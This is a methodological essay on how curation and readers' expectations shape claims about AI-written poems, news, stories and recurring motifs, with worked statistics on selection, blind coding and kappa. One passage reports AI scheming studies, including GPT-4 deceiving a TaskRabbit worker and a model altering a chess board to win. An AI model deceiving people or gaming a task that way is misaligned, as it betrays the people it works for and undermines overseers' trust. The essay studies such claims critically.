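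The 96 judges who read the chosen poems got 5.37 pairs right on average, which was not significantly better than guessing. The 89 who read random poems got 6.55 right, which was. (One sentence in the paper swaps the names of the two conditions, but the statistics leave no doubt about which was which.)

The paper's subtitle, which says that people "cannot differentiate" the two kinds of poetry, is too strong even for the chosen poems. The 95% confidence interval around 5.37 runs from about 5.0 to 5.8, so the judges may have been slightly better than chance, and the paper's Bayesian test favored guessing by a factor of only 1.8. The subtitle also doesn't mention that the poems were selected, though the abstract explains this.

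Another 384 people picked the poem they liked more in each pair. On average, they preferred the human poem in 6.23 of ten pairs when the GPT-2 poems were chosen and in 6.69 when they were random. Selection therefore removed about three quarters of the judges' advantage over guessing, but only about a quarter of the human poems' lead. Finding a GPT-2 poem without obvious signs of machine writing was apparently much easier than finding one that people liked as much as Angelou's.

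Köbis and Mossink also tested whether labels affected the judges' choices. Half of the 384 judges knew which poem in each pair was human, and the other half knew only that one of them was. The researchers expected the labels to help the human poems, but those poems won an average of 6.44 contests with labels and 6.54 without, a difference far from significant. Since all the judges knew that a machine had written one poem in every pair, the test can't show how people read a poem when they have no reason to think of machines.

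Only two people chose poems for the study, and both knew what it was meant to test. The study also used only ten pairs. Suppose two of the ten random poems were so bad that every judge spotted them, and the judges did as well on the other eight as on the chosen poems. The average score would be 2 + 8 × 0.537, or about 6.3, which is most of the way from 5.37 to 6.55. The chosen poems may have done better mainly because Köbis and Mossink removed a few very bad ones, rather than because they picked out the best.

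### Haiku picked by strangers

Köbis and Mossink suggested that other participants should do the choosing in future studies. Jimpei Hitsuwari, Yoshiyuki Ueda and two colleagues at Kyoto University did something close to this with haiku. Three people who did not take part in the later experiment rated poems by AI Issa-kun, a haiku program from Hokkaido University. According to Kyoto University's Japanese summary, *人間とAI のコラボレーションは、より創造的なアートにつながる* (2022), one group of AI haiku consisted of 20 poems that these three rated highly, and the other of 20 drawn at random.

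The researchers then asked 385 people to rate the AI haiku and human-written ones for beauty and related qualities. The chosen AI haiku scored highest, while the random AI haiku and the human haiku scored about the same. In a separate task, the participants could not tell which haiku were written by humans.

The summary's title translates roughly as "Human–AI collaboration leads to more creative art", but the humans' part in this collaboration was to rate finished poems. The raters and most of the participants were amateurs. If amateurs share some tastes, poems that three raters liked should also appeal to the 385 participants, so it isn't surprising that the chosen haiku beat the random ones.

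It is more surprising that the selected machine haiku beat the professionals' haiku. The human haiku came from a *saijiki*, a reference book of seasonal words with example poems, so editors had already selected them, but by different standards. The comparison would have been fairer if the same three raters had also picked their favorites from a large group of human haiku. The experiment does show that random haiku from this program pleased amateurs about as much as published ones. Kyoto University's English announcement, *Basho in the machine* (2022), describes this as rivaling human poets "without human help", which is fair for these readers. Experts might have ranked the groups differently, as noted in the Japanese summary.

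### News stories and propaganda

Experiments with chosen news stories help assess misuse by a propagandist who has time to generate many stories and publish the best, while experiments with random ones help assess misuse by someone running thousands of automated accounts, who has to publish whatever comes out.

In *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) first imitated a propagandist who takes the time to select outputs by hand. They had GPT-2 continue a New York Times story about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship and discarded the least believable results. According to the appendix, they looked for language errors, factual errors and stories that wandered off the subject, such as one that turned into a paragraph about a green Easter cake.

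Their filter was not very strict for the smallest model. In the appendix, they give two examples of errors they screened out, a nonexistent congressional committee and the claim that "DPRK", the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, stands for the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. Yet both errors appear in stories listed in the same appendix as ones that respondents read. Even researchers who describe a selection rule carefully may not have followed it perfectly, and readers can check here because the stories are printed in full.

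Kreps and McCain tested automated publishing in an appendix to OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of three sizes of GPT-2, and a program removed advertisements and other stray text. Nobody picked among the results, and each respondent could read a different story. The researchers found the two larger models similarly capable of producing believable disinformation. Unlike the test of hand-picked stories, which showed how convincing a GPT-2 story could be, this one showed how convincing such stories usually were. Comparing the two tests doesn't isolate the effect of hand-picking, because people took them at different times and some of the hand-picked stories came from longer prompts.

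Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, compared several levels of human involvement in one survey. They took six articles from covert Russian or Iranian campaigns, had GPT-3 write three articles on each topic, and discarded only outputs that were too short or too long. In December 2021, they asked 8,221 American adults whether they agreed with the main claim of each original article.

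| What people had read on the topic | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| GPT-3 articles, no selection | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, without the two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from an improved prompt, no selection | 46.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| Improved prompt, best of three articles per topic | 52.7% |

For the third row, a person read all 18 articles and removed the two that never made the intended claim. This raised the average by 2.1 points, so the two must have scored about 19 points below the others, which means they persuaded hardly anyone. Without them, the gap between GPT-3 and the human propagandists was no longer statistically significant. Removing a few failures may also have changed the headline result for the GPT-2 poems.

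Improving the prompt helped slightly more than removing the two articles. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a clear statement of the claim and corrected the language in its example articles, the average rose by 2.9 points without any selection.

The best-of-three figure is probably too high. Goldstein and colleagues picked the best article on each topic using the same survey answers they used to report its success, so some of the winners were lucky. If three articles were equally persuasive and each had 400 readers, the top one would score about two points above their true average by chance. Selection with the improved prompt seemed to add 6.3 points, so luck could account for a sizable part of that. A second survey of the winning articles would have corrected for this. A real propagandist would also have to pick the best article in advance or pay for a survey.

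### Who chooses and who judges

In more recent experiments, a program often chooses the outputs. *MIRAI* (2026) compares machine-generated research under three conditions: selection by a language model, selection by MIRAI (a system that predicts which research will have a high impact), and no selection. Outputs chosen by the language model beat unselected ones in 69.7% of comparisons when a language model judged, and in 79.0% when MIRAI judged. The second figure is more convincing because MIRAI had no part in choosing those outputs.

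Each judge rated its own choices higher than the other's, the language model by about three to one and MIRAI by an even wider margin. By the language model's ratings, choosing with MIRAI made the research clearer and more significant but no more novel or technically sound. Both selectors improved the output, each in the qualities it was built to look for. A published selection can therefore look excellent to readers who share the curator's taste but only moderately good to others.

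*LitBench* (2025) tested whether automatic selectors choose the stories that people prefer. Researchers trained programs on people's preferences between human-written stories, and the best program agreed with people 78% of the time. When they applied this approach to pairs of machine-written stories, human annotators chose the story that the program preferred 57% of the time and the other one 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose language model they tried as a judge, did no better than chance. Readers are no more likely to prefer a story selected by such a judge than one drawn at random, even if the judge is confident and someone advertises the story as the best of many.

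*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) likewise reports that leading language models were close to chance at judging writing quality, and gives an example of a model preferring its own paragraph to one by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux. A program trained on professional editors' changes did better. The researchers used it to rank several edited versions of a draft, and professionals' judgments agreed with its rankings.

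Different rules can also pick different texts from the same outputs. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), each of nine models wrote 20 replies to every test message. One rule, which mostly rewards content, picked the reply closest in meaning to a person's real answer. The other, which mostly rewards style, picked the reply that a detection program was most likely to mistake for human writing. Neither rule can supply a quality that all 20 replies lack, so the researchers could separate faults that selection removes from faults that the model can't avoid.

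*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) compares 39 AI images that researchers picked by hand with 482 new ones generated from the same prompts. Viewers found the hand-picked images more realistic than 84% of the new ones. This is close to the result of always correctly picking the best of five random images, which would on average beat about 83% of further ones. The researchers chose the 39 images to range from easy to hard to detect as AI-generated, so the 84% figure may not hold for all the images they had picked. In 18 of the 39 cases, the hand-picked image fooled viewers more often than any of the new images from the same prompt. Each prompt had at least 11 new images, so chance alone would have produced this in only about three cases.

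### Unselected poems that pass for human

By 2024, a chatbot's unselected poems could fool casual readers of poetry. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in the style of ten poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary American poet Dorothea Lasky, and used the first five results for each. Then 1,634 people each read five real poems by one poet and five imitations, and judged whether a human had written each one. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A second group rated ten of the poems and generally preferred the machine's.

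Judges identified randomly chosen GPT-2 poems 65.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell close to chance only when the poems had been selected. ChatGPT's first attempts passed as human more often than GPT-2's selected poems. The comparison is rough, because Porter and Machery's participants judged poems one at a time instead of in pairs, and the two studies used different human poems. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that selection had become much less important for passing as human.

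"Unselected" also means something slightly different for ChatGPT's fifty poems. Nobody picked them, but ChatGPT is an assistant, so human preferences had already influenced what it was likely to write.

Ernest Davis, who had worked with Gary Marcus to collect examples of GPT-3's failures, thought the experiment showed more about its readers than about the poems. In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, Davis (2024) complained of the poems' "staggering banality" and found almost no original thoughts or phrases in all fifty. One was the opening of *The Canterbury Tales* with some lines missing. Nearly all the others had a regular meter, and most were in four-line stanzas with simple rhymes.

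These habits make the poems easy to identify. Davis proposed a rule that attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a series of four-line stanzas with one of two common rhyme schemes. The rule correctly classified about 88% of both ChatGPT's poems and the human ones. Davis devised it after studying those same poems, which probably inflated its accuracy. But it also correctly classified about 85% of 702 poems in an anthology of human verse, so it doesn't often mistake human poems for ChatGPT's. These results don't show how well it would identify new ChatGPT poems, especially if the prompt asked for free verse.

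The claim that people can't tell the poems apart is true of Porter and Machery's participants, about 90% of whom read poetry a few times a year or less, but not of anyone who knows what to look for. Davis expected that participants would have scored very high if they had first seen five examples of each kind. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. Davis accepted Porter and Machery's explanation that people liked the imitations because they are easier to understand. A casual reader may reasonably prefer a cheerful, simple poem to a difficult one by Whitman.

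Readers' training also affects which outputs they prefer. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compares excerpts by newer models with excerpts by expert writers. When the models worked only from instructions and examples in the prompt, 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing strongly preferred the human excerpts. The 516 other college-educated readers rated the AI excerpts higher for writing quality. The trained readers agreed with one another moderately well, and the others hardly at all. An editor choosing outputs for the general public may therefore need to do very little selection, but one choosing for writers still has good reason to be selective.

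### Choosing by theme

When a model writes better, a curator can choose more freely by subject. Suppose Ines generates twelve ferry stories, and 8% of the model's stories cast doubt on their own reality, regardless of how well they are written. If only one story in ten is good enough to print, she has about a 9% chance of getting a printable one with this motif. If every story is good enough, the chance is 63%. She has to select mostly for readability with a weak model, but a fluent one lets her select entirely by her taste for the uncanny. Readers will also see no clumsy sentences to remind them that someone chose the story.

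None of these experiments measured how selection changes the frequency of a motif. They tested whether selected texts were more beautiful, more persuasive or harder to detect, and two sets of poems can score the same on all three even if one is full of prophecies and the other is about gardens. Köbis and Mossink may have preferred gloomy poems, for example, but their results wouldn't show it. To measure the effect, researchers would have to classify the themes of both the chosen and the rejected texts without knowing which were which.

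Porter and Machery kept the first five poems ChatGPT generated for each poet, so their sample gives a rough idea of how often a feature appears. Davis noticed that all five imitations of T. S. Eliot contain "city" or "cityscape". If fewer than about 55% of ChatGPT's Eliot imitations contained either word, the chance of all five containing one would be less than 5%. These five unselected poems are better evidence of how common those words are in ChatGPT's Eliot imitations than the nearly 100 selected poems in *I Am Code* are of how common dark poems are in its model's output.

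Other research on machine-written verse has found similar repetition. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), a study of how readers respond to Czech poetry, cites a 2024 comparison in which AI poems in English were less diverse than human ones, partly because their meanings were so similar. If a model keeps writing about one subject, a curator who wants another may have to change the prompt.

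The Eliot count has its own weaknesses. Davis noticed the word after reading the poems, and with ten groups of five poems, some word is likely to appear by chance in every poem of at least one group. Eliot also wrote often about cities, so the prompt probably explains much of the repetition.

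## How readers' expectations produce recurring motifs

Ernest Davis noticed the word "city" in ChatGPT's Eliot imitations only after reading them, and people identify most of the motifs they report in model output the same way. They read a batch of texts, feel that the texts share something, and find a word for it, such as "cosmic" or "self-referential". They usually know that a machine wrote the texts and often have some idea of what machines write about, so they can find a recurring motif even if no curator has selected the texts.

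### Categories drawn up after reading

Suppose a reader would accept any of 20 themes as a motif worth reporting, such as prophecy, mirrors, dreams, cosmic unity or text that refers to its own generation. Suppose also that each theme appears by chance in 5% of passages, independently of the others. The probability that a passage contains none of them is then 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so about 64% of passages contain at least one.

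A motif can be called recurring after only two appearances, which can easily happen by chance. In ten passages, any particular theme has about a 9% chance of appearing at least twice. If a reader would welcome any of twenty themes equally, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 83%. A reader who then reports that mirrors keep turning up is correct, but leaves out the other themes that would have been just as welcome, and may never have thought of them as candidates.

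Themes with broad names are even easier to match. One of Ines's dull ferry stories might have a clerk filling in a logbook. A reader looking for self-reference could count the logbook as a text within the text, while one interested in bureaucracy would see paperwork. If loose definitions raise each theme's share of passages from 5% to 15%, 96% of passages contain at least one of the twenty themes.

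The "Bible code" is a well-documented example of the effects of such freedom, even though it involved no vague themes. In 1994, Witztum, Rips and Rosenberg published statistical evidence that the Hebrew text of Genesis contains hidden references to rabbis who lived long after it was written. They looked for words spelled out by letters at equal distances, such as every fiftieth letter, and measured how close each rabbi's name lay to the date of his birth or death. Then they shuffled the dates among the rabbis to see how often the wrong dates did as well. They put the odds of getting their result by chance at 1 in 60,000.

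A famous rabbi can have many names, including titles, acronyms and variant spellings, and the three researchers had used far fewer than half of those available. In *Solving the Bible Code Puzzle*, McKay, Bar-Natan and colleagues (1999) chose differently from the same pool, keeping 83 of the researchers' names, dropping 20 and adding 29. With this list, they found nothing of interest in Genesis but got a one-in-a-million result in the opening of a Hebrew translation of *War and Peace*. These were matches between names and dates, not prophecies.

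McKay and colleagues also asked Simcha Emanuel, a historian at Tel Aviv University who had not seen the original list, to write down names for the same 32 rabbis. On the most favorable of four measures, 23% of random shufflings did at least as well as the true dates. Two further lists by Emanuel gave 40% and 25%. McKay and colleagues then asked for changes that brought the last list closer to the style of the original. Its most favorable figure fell to 1.7%, or about 7% after correcting for picking the best of four measures, which is still unremarkable.

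A reader who sorts passages into motifs has the same freedom as someone choosing names for rabbis, and also decides whether each passage matches, whereas a computer checked the letters in the names. Neither person has to be dishonest to bias the result. McKay and colleagues did not speculate about how the original list of names had come to favor Genesis.

The comparison fails in one important way because language models do use some images more often than others, as Fortier and colleagues found when they counted rivers in metaphors about time. A motif may therefore be real even if a reader could have found one in any text. Anyone with access to a model can also generate new texts and look for the motif again, which isn't possible with Genesis because its text is fixed.

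### Vague passages and trusting readers

The psychologist Bertram Forer showed how easily people find a specific meaning in a general text. *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) describes how he gave a personality test to 39 students in his introductory psychology class. A week later, each student received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. All the sketches contained the same 13 statements, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." Most of the statements came from a newsstand astrology book.

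The students rated how well the sketch captured their personality on a scale of 0 to 5, and the average was 4.26. On average, they accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements as true. The most skeptical student accepted only five and gave the sketch a 2, but still rated the test itself at 4. Forer found no significant relationship between how many statements a student accepted and how highly the student rated the test.

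A passage about "the pattern behind the words" is vague in much the same way as one of Forer's statements. One reader will take it as cosmic unity and another as a machine describing itself. Forer also concluded that people judge a whole personality sketch less critically than its individual statements. It is therefore safer to ask whether a character says a program is writing the story than to ask whether the story feels self-aware.

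Forer's students were mostly right about what they read. They were critical of themselves, but they wrongly thought this set them apart. Similarly, a reader can be right that a model's story mentions fate and wrong to think this is unusual. Forer had seated the students two seats apart so that they couldn't compare sketches. When he read the first statement aloud and asked who had something similar, every hand went up. Readers can make the equivalent comparison for a motif in model output by looking at stories that people wrote from the same opening.

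Knowing that an AI wrote a text can also make a vague passage seem more specific. Readers would take the invented line "People ask me about the sea, which I have never seen" to be about geography or longing if a schoolteacher from an inland town had written it, but about having no body if a language model had. *I Am Code* is a collection of AI-written poems whose editors read every "I" knowing that a model had produced it, and one of the themes they noticed was the speaker's troubled identity as an AI.

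A study at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań shows that an authorship label alone can change how people experience a poem. According to Science in Poland's *Algorithm as a poet?*, Maja Stańko-Kaczmarek's team gave 123 adults the same short, rhyming poem, *Everyday Life*, by an amateur poet. The researchers randomly presented it as written by a human, as written by an AI, or with no author named. Readers who thought an AI had written it found it less original, less beautiful and less moving, but also more complex and harder to interpret. Ratings of coherence did not differ significantly. The article opens by saying that people rate AI-generated poems lower, but nobody in the study read an AI-generated poem.

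The higher difficulty ratings could mean that people search harder for meaning when they believe a machine wrote the text, or that they give up sooner. The ratings fit either explanation, and the article does not report what readers thought the poem was about. The study also used a single poem, with about 40 readers for each version. In Köbis and Mossink's earlier experiment, labels did not significantly affect which poem people preferred. A more direct test would show readers a poem under either byline, ask each to describe its subject in one sentence, and have someone who can't see the byline count the answers that mention machines.

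A preface can strengthen such expectations. Janus opens *Language Ex Machina* by asking readers to trust that everything in it is there for a reason. Readers normally count a senseless sentence against the text, but those who accept Janus's request keep looking for a meaning and see any failure to find one as their own. Forer similarly wrote that people accept superficial descriptions of themselves most readily when the situation carries prestige.

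The request isn't unreasonable, since Janus did choose the passages, and readers of difficult poetry trust the poet in the same way. But any meaning readers find this way may come from the model, from Janus or from the readers themselves. Janus could test how much the trust contributes by including a few randomly chosen discarded passages in some copies. If readers found just as much meaning in those, the choice of passages would matter less than the preface implies.

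### A leak or a continuation?

In late July 2026, people discovered that Claude Opus 5, a new assistant from Anthropic, sometimes responded to an unfinished message by writing an entire document. Some of these documents looked like messages from other users, and some readers concluded that private data was leaking. On July 27, the day the first examples circulated on Twitter, Nolan (2026) reported in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* that such conversations had turned up in Google search results. The two events have no known connection, but the news may have encouraged readers who had heard it to explain the documents as a leak.

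*What Claude Saw Below* (Nicholls, 2026) gives the fullest account of reading these outputs. Nicholls, who studies how chatbots reinforce delusions, generated several hundred outputs, mostly with the message "see the below —" or a variant. The second was an accurate short biography of Nicholls's late father. In the twelfth, written in oddly spaced letters, Nicholls read a claim that a paper on the adjustable "dials" of language models had been waking the model rather than studying it.

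Nicholls considers a leak very unlikely, for three reasons. First, the model used Claude's habitual expressions, such as "load-bearing" and "genuinely", even when it wrote in a user's voice. Second, many outputs contained details of Nicholls's life, which could not have come from a stranger's conversation. Third, a model trained on a great many user messages can write new ones without copying any of them. The second reason rules out a leak only for outputs that contain such details, but the other two apply more widely.

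Generating more outputs can test the idea further. In late 2025, according to Simon Willison's weblog, a user suspected that Claude 4.5 Opus had invented a document about its own character. The user regenerated the response ten times and got the same text each time, apart from one dropped parenthesis. Anthropic later confirmed that the document was real. Models tend to reproduce memorized text almost word for word, but Nicholls's outputs varied wildly. That variation is evidence against memorized documents, though a fault that delivered other people's live messages would also produce different text each time.

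*I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -” and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer* (2026), a post on the blog Austin's Nerdy Things, describes a test whose results fit much better with the model continuing its prompt than with it leaking another user's message. The blogger sent the model the first lines of a web page's settings, ending with the word "post". The replies began with "_id", "_title" and "_categories", which complete the setting names "post_id", "post_title" and "post_categories". Another user's message is unlikely to begin by completing a word the blogger had just typed. Separately, the blogger noperator also worried that an output contained other users' prompts, and Anthropic replied that it was not a privacy leak of any kind.

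If the model was continuing the text it was given, its recurring themes should depend on that text. The most common theme in Nicholls's outputs was a user, often named Luke, as Nicholls is, sliding into psychosis. Claude's interface adds saved notes about the user to the prompt, and the notes about Nicholls were full of research on delusions. The second most common theme was consciousness, which appeared most reliably when Nicholls added a marker that opens the model's reasoning, followed by words such as "I am a" or "The truth is".

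Saved notes can't fully explain the outputs about mental illness, because other people saw them too. In *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a post on LessWrong, another user describes first suspecting a leak, then deciding that the model was completing an unfinished prompt. One commenter had gotten almost nothing but psychosis, flattery and attempts to break the model's rules, but had nearly always asked for a "transcript" and acknowledged that this might have skewed the results. The post's writer answered that people share alarming outputs more often than recipes, and that the post itself linked to the most shocking ones. The writer still thought that the model produced more of this material than average. Nobody in the thread counted outputs from a neutral prompt, so readers can't tell how much more.

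Nicholls found that reading many outputs together made each one less persuasive. Given the same opening words, the model wrote in one output that it was conscious and in another that it had no inner life. Someone who had seen only one of these might have taken it for a sincere admission.

Nicholls was more impressed by another output, in which the model generated a refusal to continue "this exercise" and a complaint that every earlier paragraph had presented it as a mind in difficulty. Nicholls suggested that the model had inferred the experiment from what it knew about its user, but admitted that this might be reading too much into the output. It probably was, because among several hundred outputs, many about troubled minds, one or two are likely to fit the experimenter's situation by accident, and the experimenter is the reader most likely to notice.

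### From anecdotes to counts

Researchers who studied apes in the 1960s and 1970s had a similar problem. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares their work with recent research on AI "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend. The chimpanzee Washoe, who knew 132 signs, signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Her trainers took this as a new compound word, but they had not worked out how often such apt pairs would appear by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded every interaction between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. Nim's longest "sentence" was a repetitive 16-sign plea for an orange, and the recordings showed that the trainers had been cueing Nim without realizing it.

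Summerfield and colleagues find the same weaknesses in several studies of scheming. In a well-known story, GPT-4 deceives a worker hired through the website TaskRabbit, but a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit. They also criticize a study of models that cheat at chess for defining hacking too broadly. The study counted direct changes to the board, which one model attempted in 74% of games, but it also allowed unexpected moves to count, and these may simply be bad moves. They recommend that researchers who publish a striking example also report how often the behavior occurred and under what conditions.

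Defenders of such experiments can reasonably argue that no control group is needed when the purpose is to find failures, because a single bad output refutes the claim that a model always follows its rules. Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can reveal risks, but say that without repetition nobody knows whether the output reflects a tendency or an accident. They also concede that the comparison with apes fails because AI systems are improving quickly, so a slow and careful study may be out of date by the time it appears.

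Defenders also object to the paper's advice to avoid words like "believes" and "wants". They argue that these are the natural words for describing a character that a model plays. Someone counting motifs doesn't need to settle this dispute, because they can record that a narrator claims to be conscious without deciding anything about the program that generated the story.

Researchers usually make such records by *blind coding*, which means classifying texts by categories fixed in advance, without knowing where each text came from. Ines could write a rule such as "a character or the narrator states that someone or something is writing the story", and note that diaries and logbooks don't count. She would then mix 100 of the model's ferry stories with 100 that people wrote from the same opening, remove the source labels, and give them to two coders who work separately. The blinding won't be perfect,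 because some stories may contain phrases that reveal that the model wrote them, but the coders won't know which stories they are expected to find strange.

If the two coders often disagree, the rule is too vague or the motif is partly in the eye of the reader. The percentage of texts on which they agree is a poor guide, because two people marking texts at random would also agree on many of them. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

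κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose each coder marks 30% of the texts and they agree on 80%. By chance, both would mark a text with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and neither would mark it with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Chance agreement is therefore 58%, and

κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, so 0.52 is only moderate. Of 100 texts, both coders marked 20, each marked another 10 alone, and neither marked the remaining 60. Anyone reporting how common the motif is could choose 20%, counting only the texts both coders marked, or 40%, counting the texts either coder marked.

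Simple agreement is even more misleading when a motif is rare. Suppose each coder marks 5 texts out of 100 and they have only one of those texts in common. They agree on 92 texts, but 91 of those are texts that neither coder marked. Chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is only about 0.16.

A high kappa shows that two coders applied a rule in the same way, but the rule may still be a bad one. If both count any mention of stars as cosmic, they will agree very well. This is one reason to include the human stories, since coders using such a loose rule will mark many of those as cosmic too.

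### Patterns that no list would include

With fixed categories, researchers can find only what they thought to look for. A close reader may notice a turn of phrase, an odd ending or a link between two images that nobody would have put on a list. Researchers who accepted only motifs they had named in advance would miss most of what is distinctive about a model's writing.

Readers can, however, get an idea from close reading and then test it on new samples. The blogger behind Austin's Nerdy Things found "cartograph" in the first line of 14 of 160 early responses to prompts with almost no content. The blogger then sent the unfinished title "The Cartographer of" twelve times, and every completion named something missing or unmade, such as "Vanished" or "Unwritten". Few people would have thought to include this motif in a list of categories.

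The blogger then had Claude Opus 5 itself run the tests. They fixed a list of words for absence before the run and tried the same title with other occupations. By this list, 10 of 12 titles for the cartographer referred to absence, as did 15 of 24 for an archivist, but only 4 of 24 for a blacksmith and none of 24 for a cobbler. Adding the heading "A Short Story" did not make absence more common in the blacksmith's titles, so a general habit of literary fiction doesn't seem to explain the difference. The blogger collected extra samples only for the occupations with unclear results, which could have introduced a little bias, but the gap is much too wide for that to explain it.

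The reason for the gap is less certain. The blogger thinks absence goes with people who make representations, as mapmakers do, rather than objects. But librarians, who also scored high, mostly look after books that others wrote. Perhaps any occupation that involves documents would have the same effect. Trying portrait painters and postal clerks would help separate the two explanations.

The same post shows how easily a category can expand after a successful test. Many of the craft workers' titles contained the names of invented villages, and the word list had counted nearly all of these as free of absence. The blogger then found "Hollow" 16 times, "Ash" 8 times and "Thorn" 7 times among 81 place names, and decided that the village names expressed absence too. A category that includes thorns is so broad that hardly any result could have contradicted the theory.

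Nicholls noticed that many of the most disturbing outputs switched at the end to a speaker who disowned what came before, for example by presenting it as a passage from a novel. This pattern still needs a test of this kind. Someone could generate 200 new outputs and cut each in half. One coder would mark the disturbing first halves, and another, who had not seen the first halves, would mark the second halves in which a speaker disowns something. If Nicholls is right, such endings should be clearly more common after disturbing beginnings than after harmless ones. The test may have to use Claude Opus 4.8, because Nicholls has not been able to trigger the glitch reliably in Opus 5 since August 2.

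## Counting motifs in complete sets of outputs

A motif that readers notice in a few chosen texts may turn out to be common, rare or absent once somebody counts it in every output. Researchers have now done this for several kinds of model. Base models given open prompts almost never refer to themselves. The assistant Claude Opus 4 did talk about cosmic unity very often, but mainly in long conversations with a copy of itself, and the motif later disappeared from Anthropic's newer models. Nobody seems to have counted prophecies.

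### Base models with open prompts

No published study seems to have run a base model from an empty prompt and counted the mystical or self-referential passages. The closest attempt is a pilot in the LessWrong post *minimal prompt induction of self talk in base llms*, which ran the base version of Llama-3-8B about 20 times per prompt, repeatedly feeding the output back in as the next input, and searched the results for phrases such as "I am an assistant". Stray text from the command-line program got into the runs meant to have no prompt. Those runs produced mostly repetition and a single match.

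A longer prompt led to lines such as "The theme of the work is poetry." Someone collecting self-aware texts could print that line and leave out the gibberish around it.

In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) gave ten short open prompts, such as "There is no user request. Generate.", to eight base models and the assistants made from them. Each model received each prompt ten times, so the base models produced 800 outputs. Claude Opus 4.8 scored how strongly each output referred to the model that wrote it, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (strongly). The base models averaged 0.04 and the assistants averaged 0.63. Because a self-referring output could score 1 or 2, these averages mean that between 2% and 4% of the base models' outputs referred to the model, compared with between 32% and 63% of the assistants' outputs.

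Maczan also ran the assistants without their *chat template*, the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak.

| Average self-reference score (0 to 2) | Base model | Assistant, no chat template | Assistant with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open prompts | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| Prompts inviting self-reference | 0.72 | 1.27 | 1.90 |
| Factual questions | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.003 |

On open prompts, removing the template eliminated most of the difference between the assistants and the base models. When the prompt invited self-reference, even the base models produced a fair amount of it.

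Claude's scores agreed well with Maczan's on 87 outputs, with a weighted kappa of 0.88. But the scale measures only one of the motifs in Janus's texts. A passage in which a Victorian lady wonders whether she is dreaming would probably score 0, because it doesn't refer to a language model. The models were also small, with at most 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), while GPT-3 had 175 billion.

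Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, counted how often base models wrote in the first person as an AI. The prompts presented ten statements about inner life in five different ways, which should produce such writing far more often than an empty prompt would. Pythia-410M, a small model trained on text from before chatbot transcripts were common, wrote this way in 62 of 42,500 continuations, or 0.15%. Šekrst read all 62 and judged them accidental.

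The base version of OLMo 2 1B learned from newer text, which includes some chatbot transcripts. At the end of this first training, it wrote as an AI in 1.8% of continuations. Šekrst also sampled it at many earlier points and found 765 cases in all, 74% of them from prompts that began a story about a chatbot. The model mentioned AI in the third person much more often, in 29% of continuations. It wrote as an AI mostly when a story called for it, and the poems in *I Am Code* fit this pattern, since the editors' prompts named an AI as the poet.

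### Subjects that assistants fall back on

The largest count of nearly unprompted text covers only assistants. For *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) drew 16,000 samples from each of 16 models, at temperature 1 and without chat templates. They started each sample with one of 36 neutral openings, such as "Actually," or "This article presents,", or with punctuation alone. A language model then labeled every sample by subject.

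The GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1% of samples and mathematics in 24.6%. The Llama models tended more toward literature, at 9.1%. Religion made up 4.6% of the DeepSeek models' output, 2.6% of the Qwen models', 1.9% of the Llama models' and less than 0.05% of the GPT-OSS models'. The religion figures are not a count of mystical writing. The religious sample that Kwon and Zou print is Bible study citing Matthew and Hebrews. A passage about cosmic unity might have gone under philosophy, and a story whose hero doubts that the world is real would probably have gone under literature.

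The labels are also fairly rough. When three models labeled the same 32,768 samples, all three agreed on 63% of them. Before labeling, Kwon and Zou cut off any text that had begun to repeat itself, which happened in 6.8% of samples. This makes sense for identifying subjects, but it would probably have removed the part that disturbed people in the *I Am Code* poem that repeats "HELP ME" to the end. Kwon and Zou have published all 256,000 samples, so anyone could count the mystical or self-aware passages in them.

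An empty prompt would not have given a neutral result either. *Moir* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave the assistant version of OLMo-2-7B only the marker that begins every text. In over 52% of samples, the model started a chat by producing the marker that opens an assistant's turn. After a single random token, no first token appeared in more than 0.66% of samples.

### Two copies of Claude

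The best evidence for a mystical motif comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's 2025 report on the model's testing. Researchers connected two copies of the model and gave them minimal instructions, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or blank messages. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that conversations tend to settle into.

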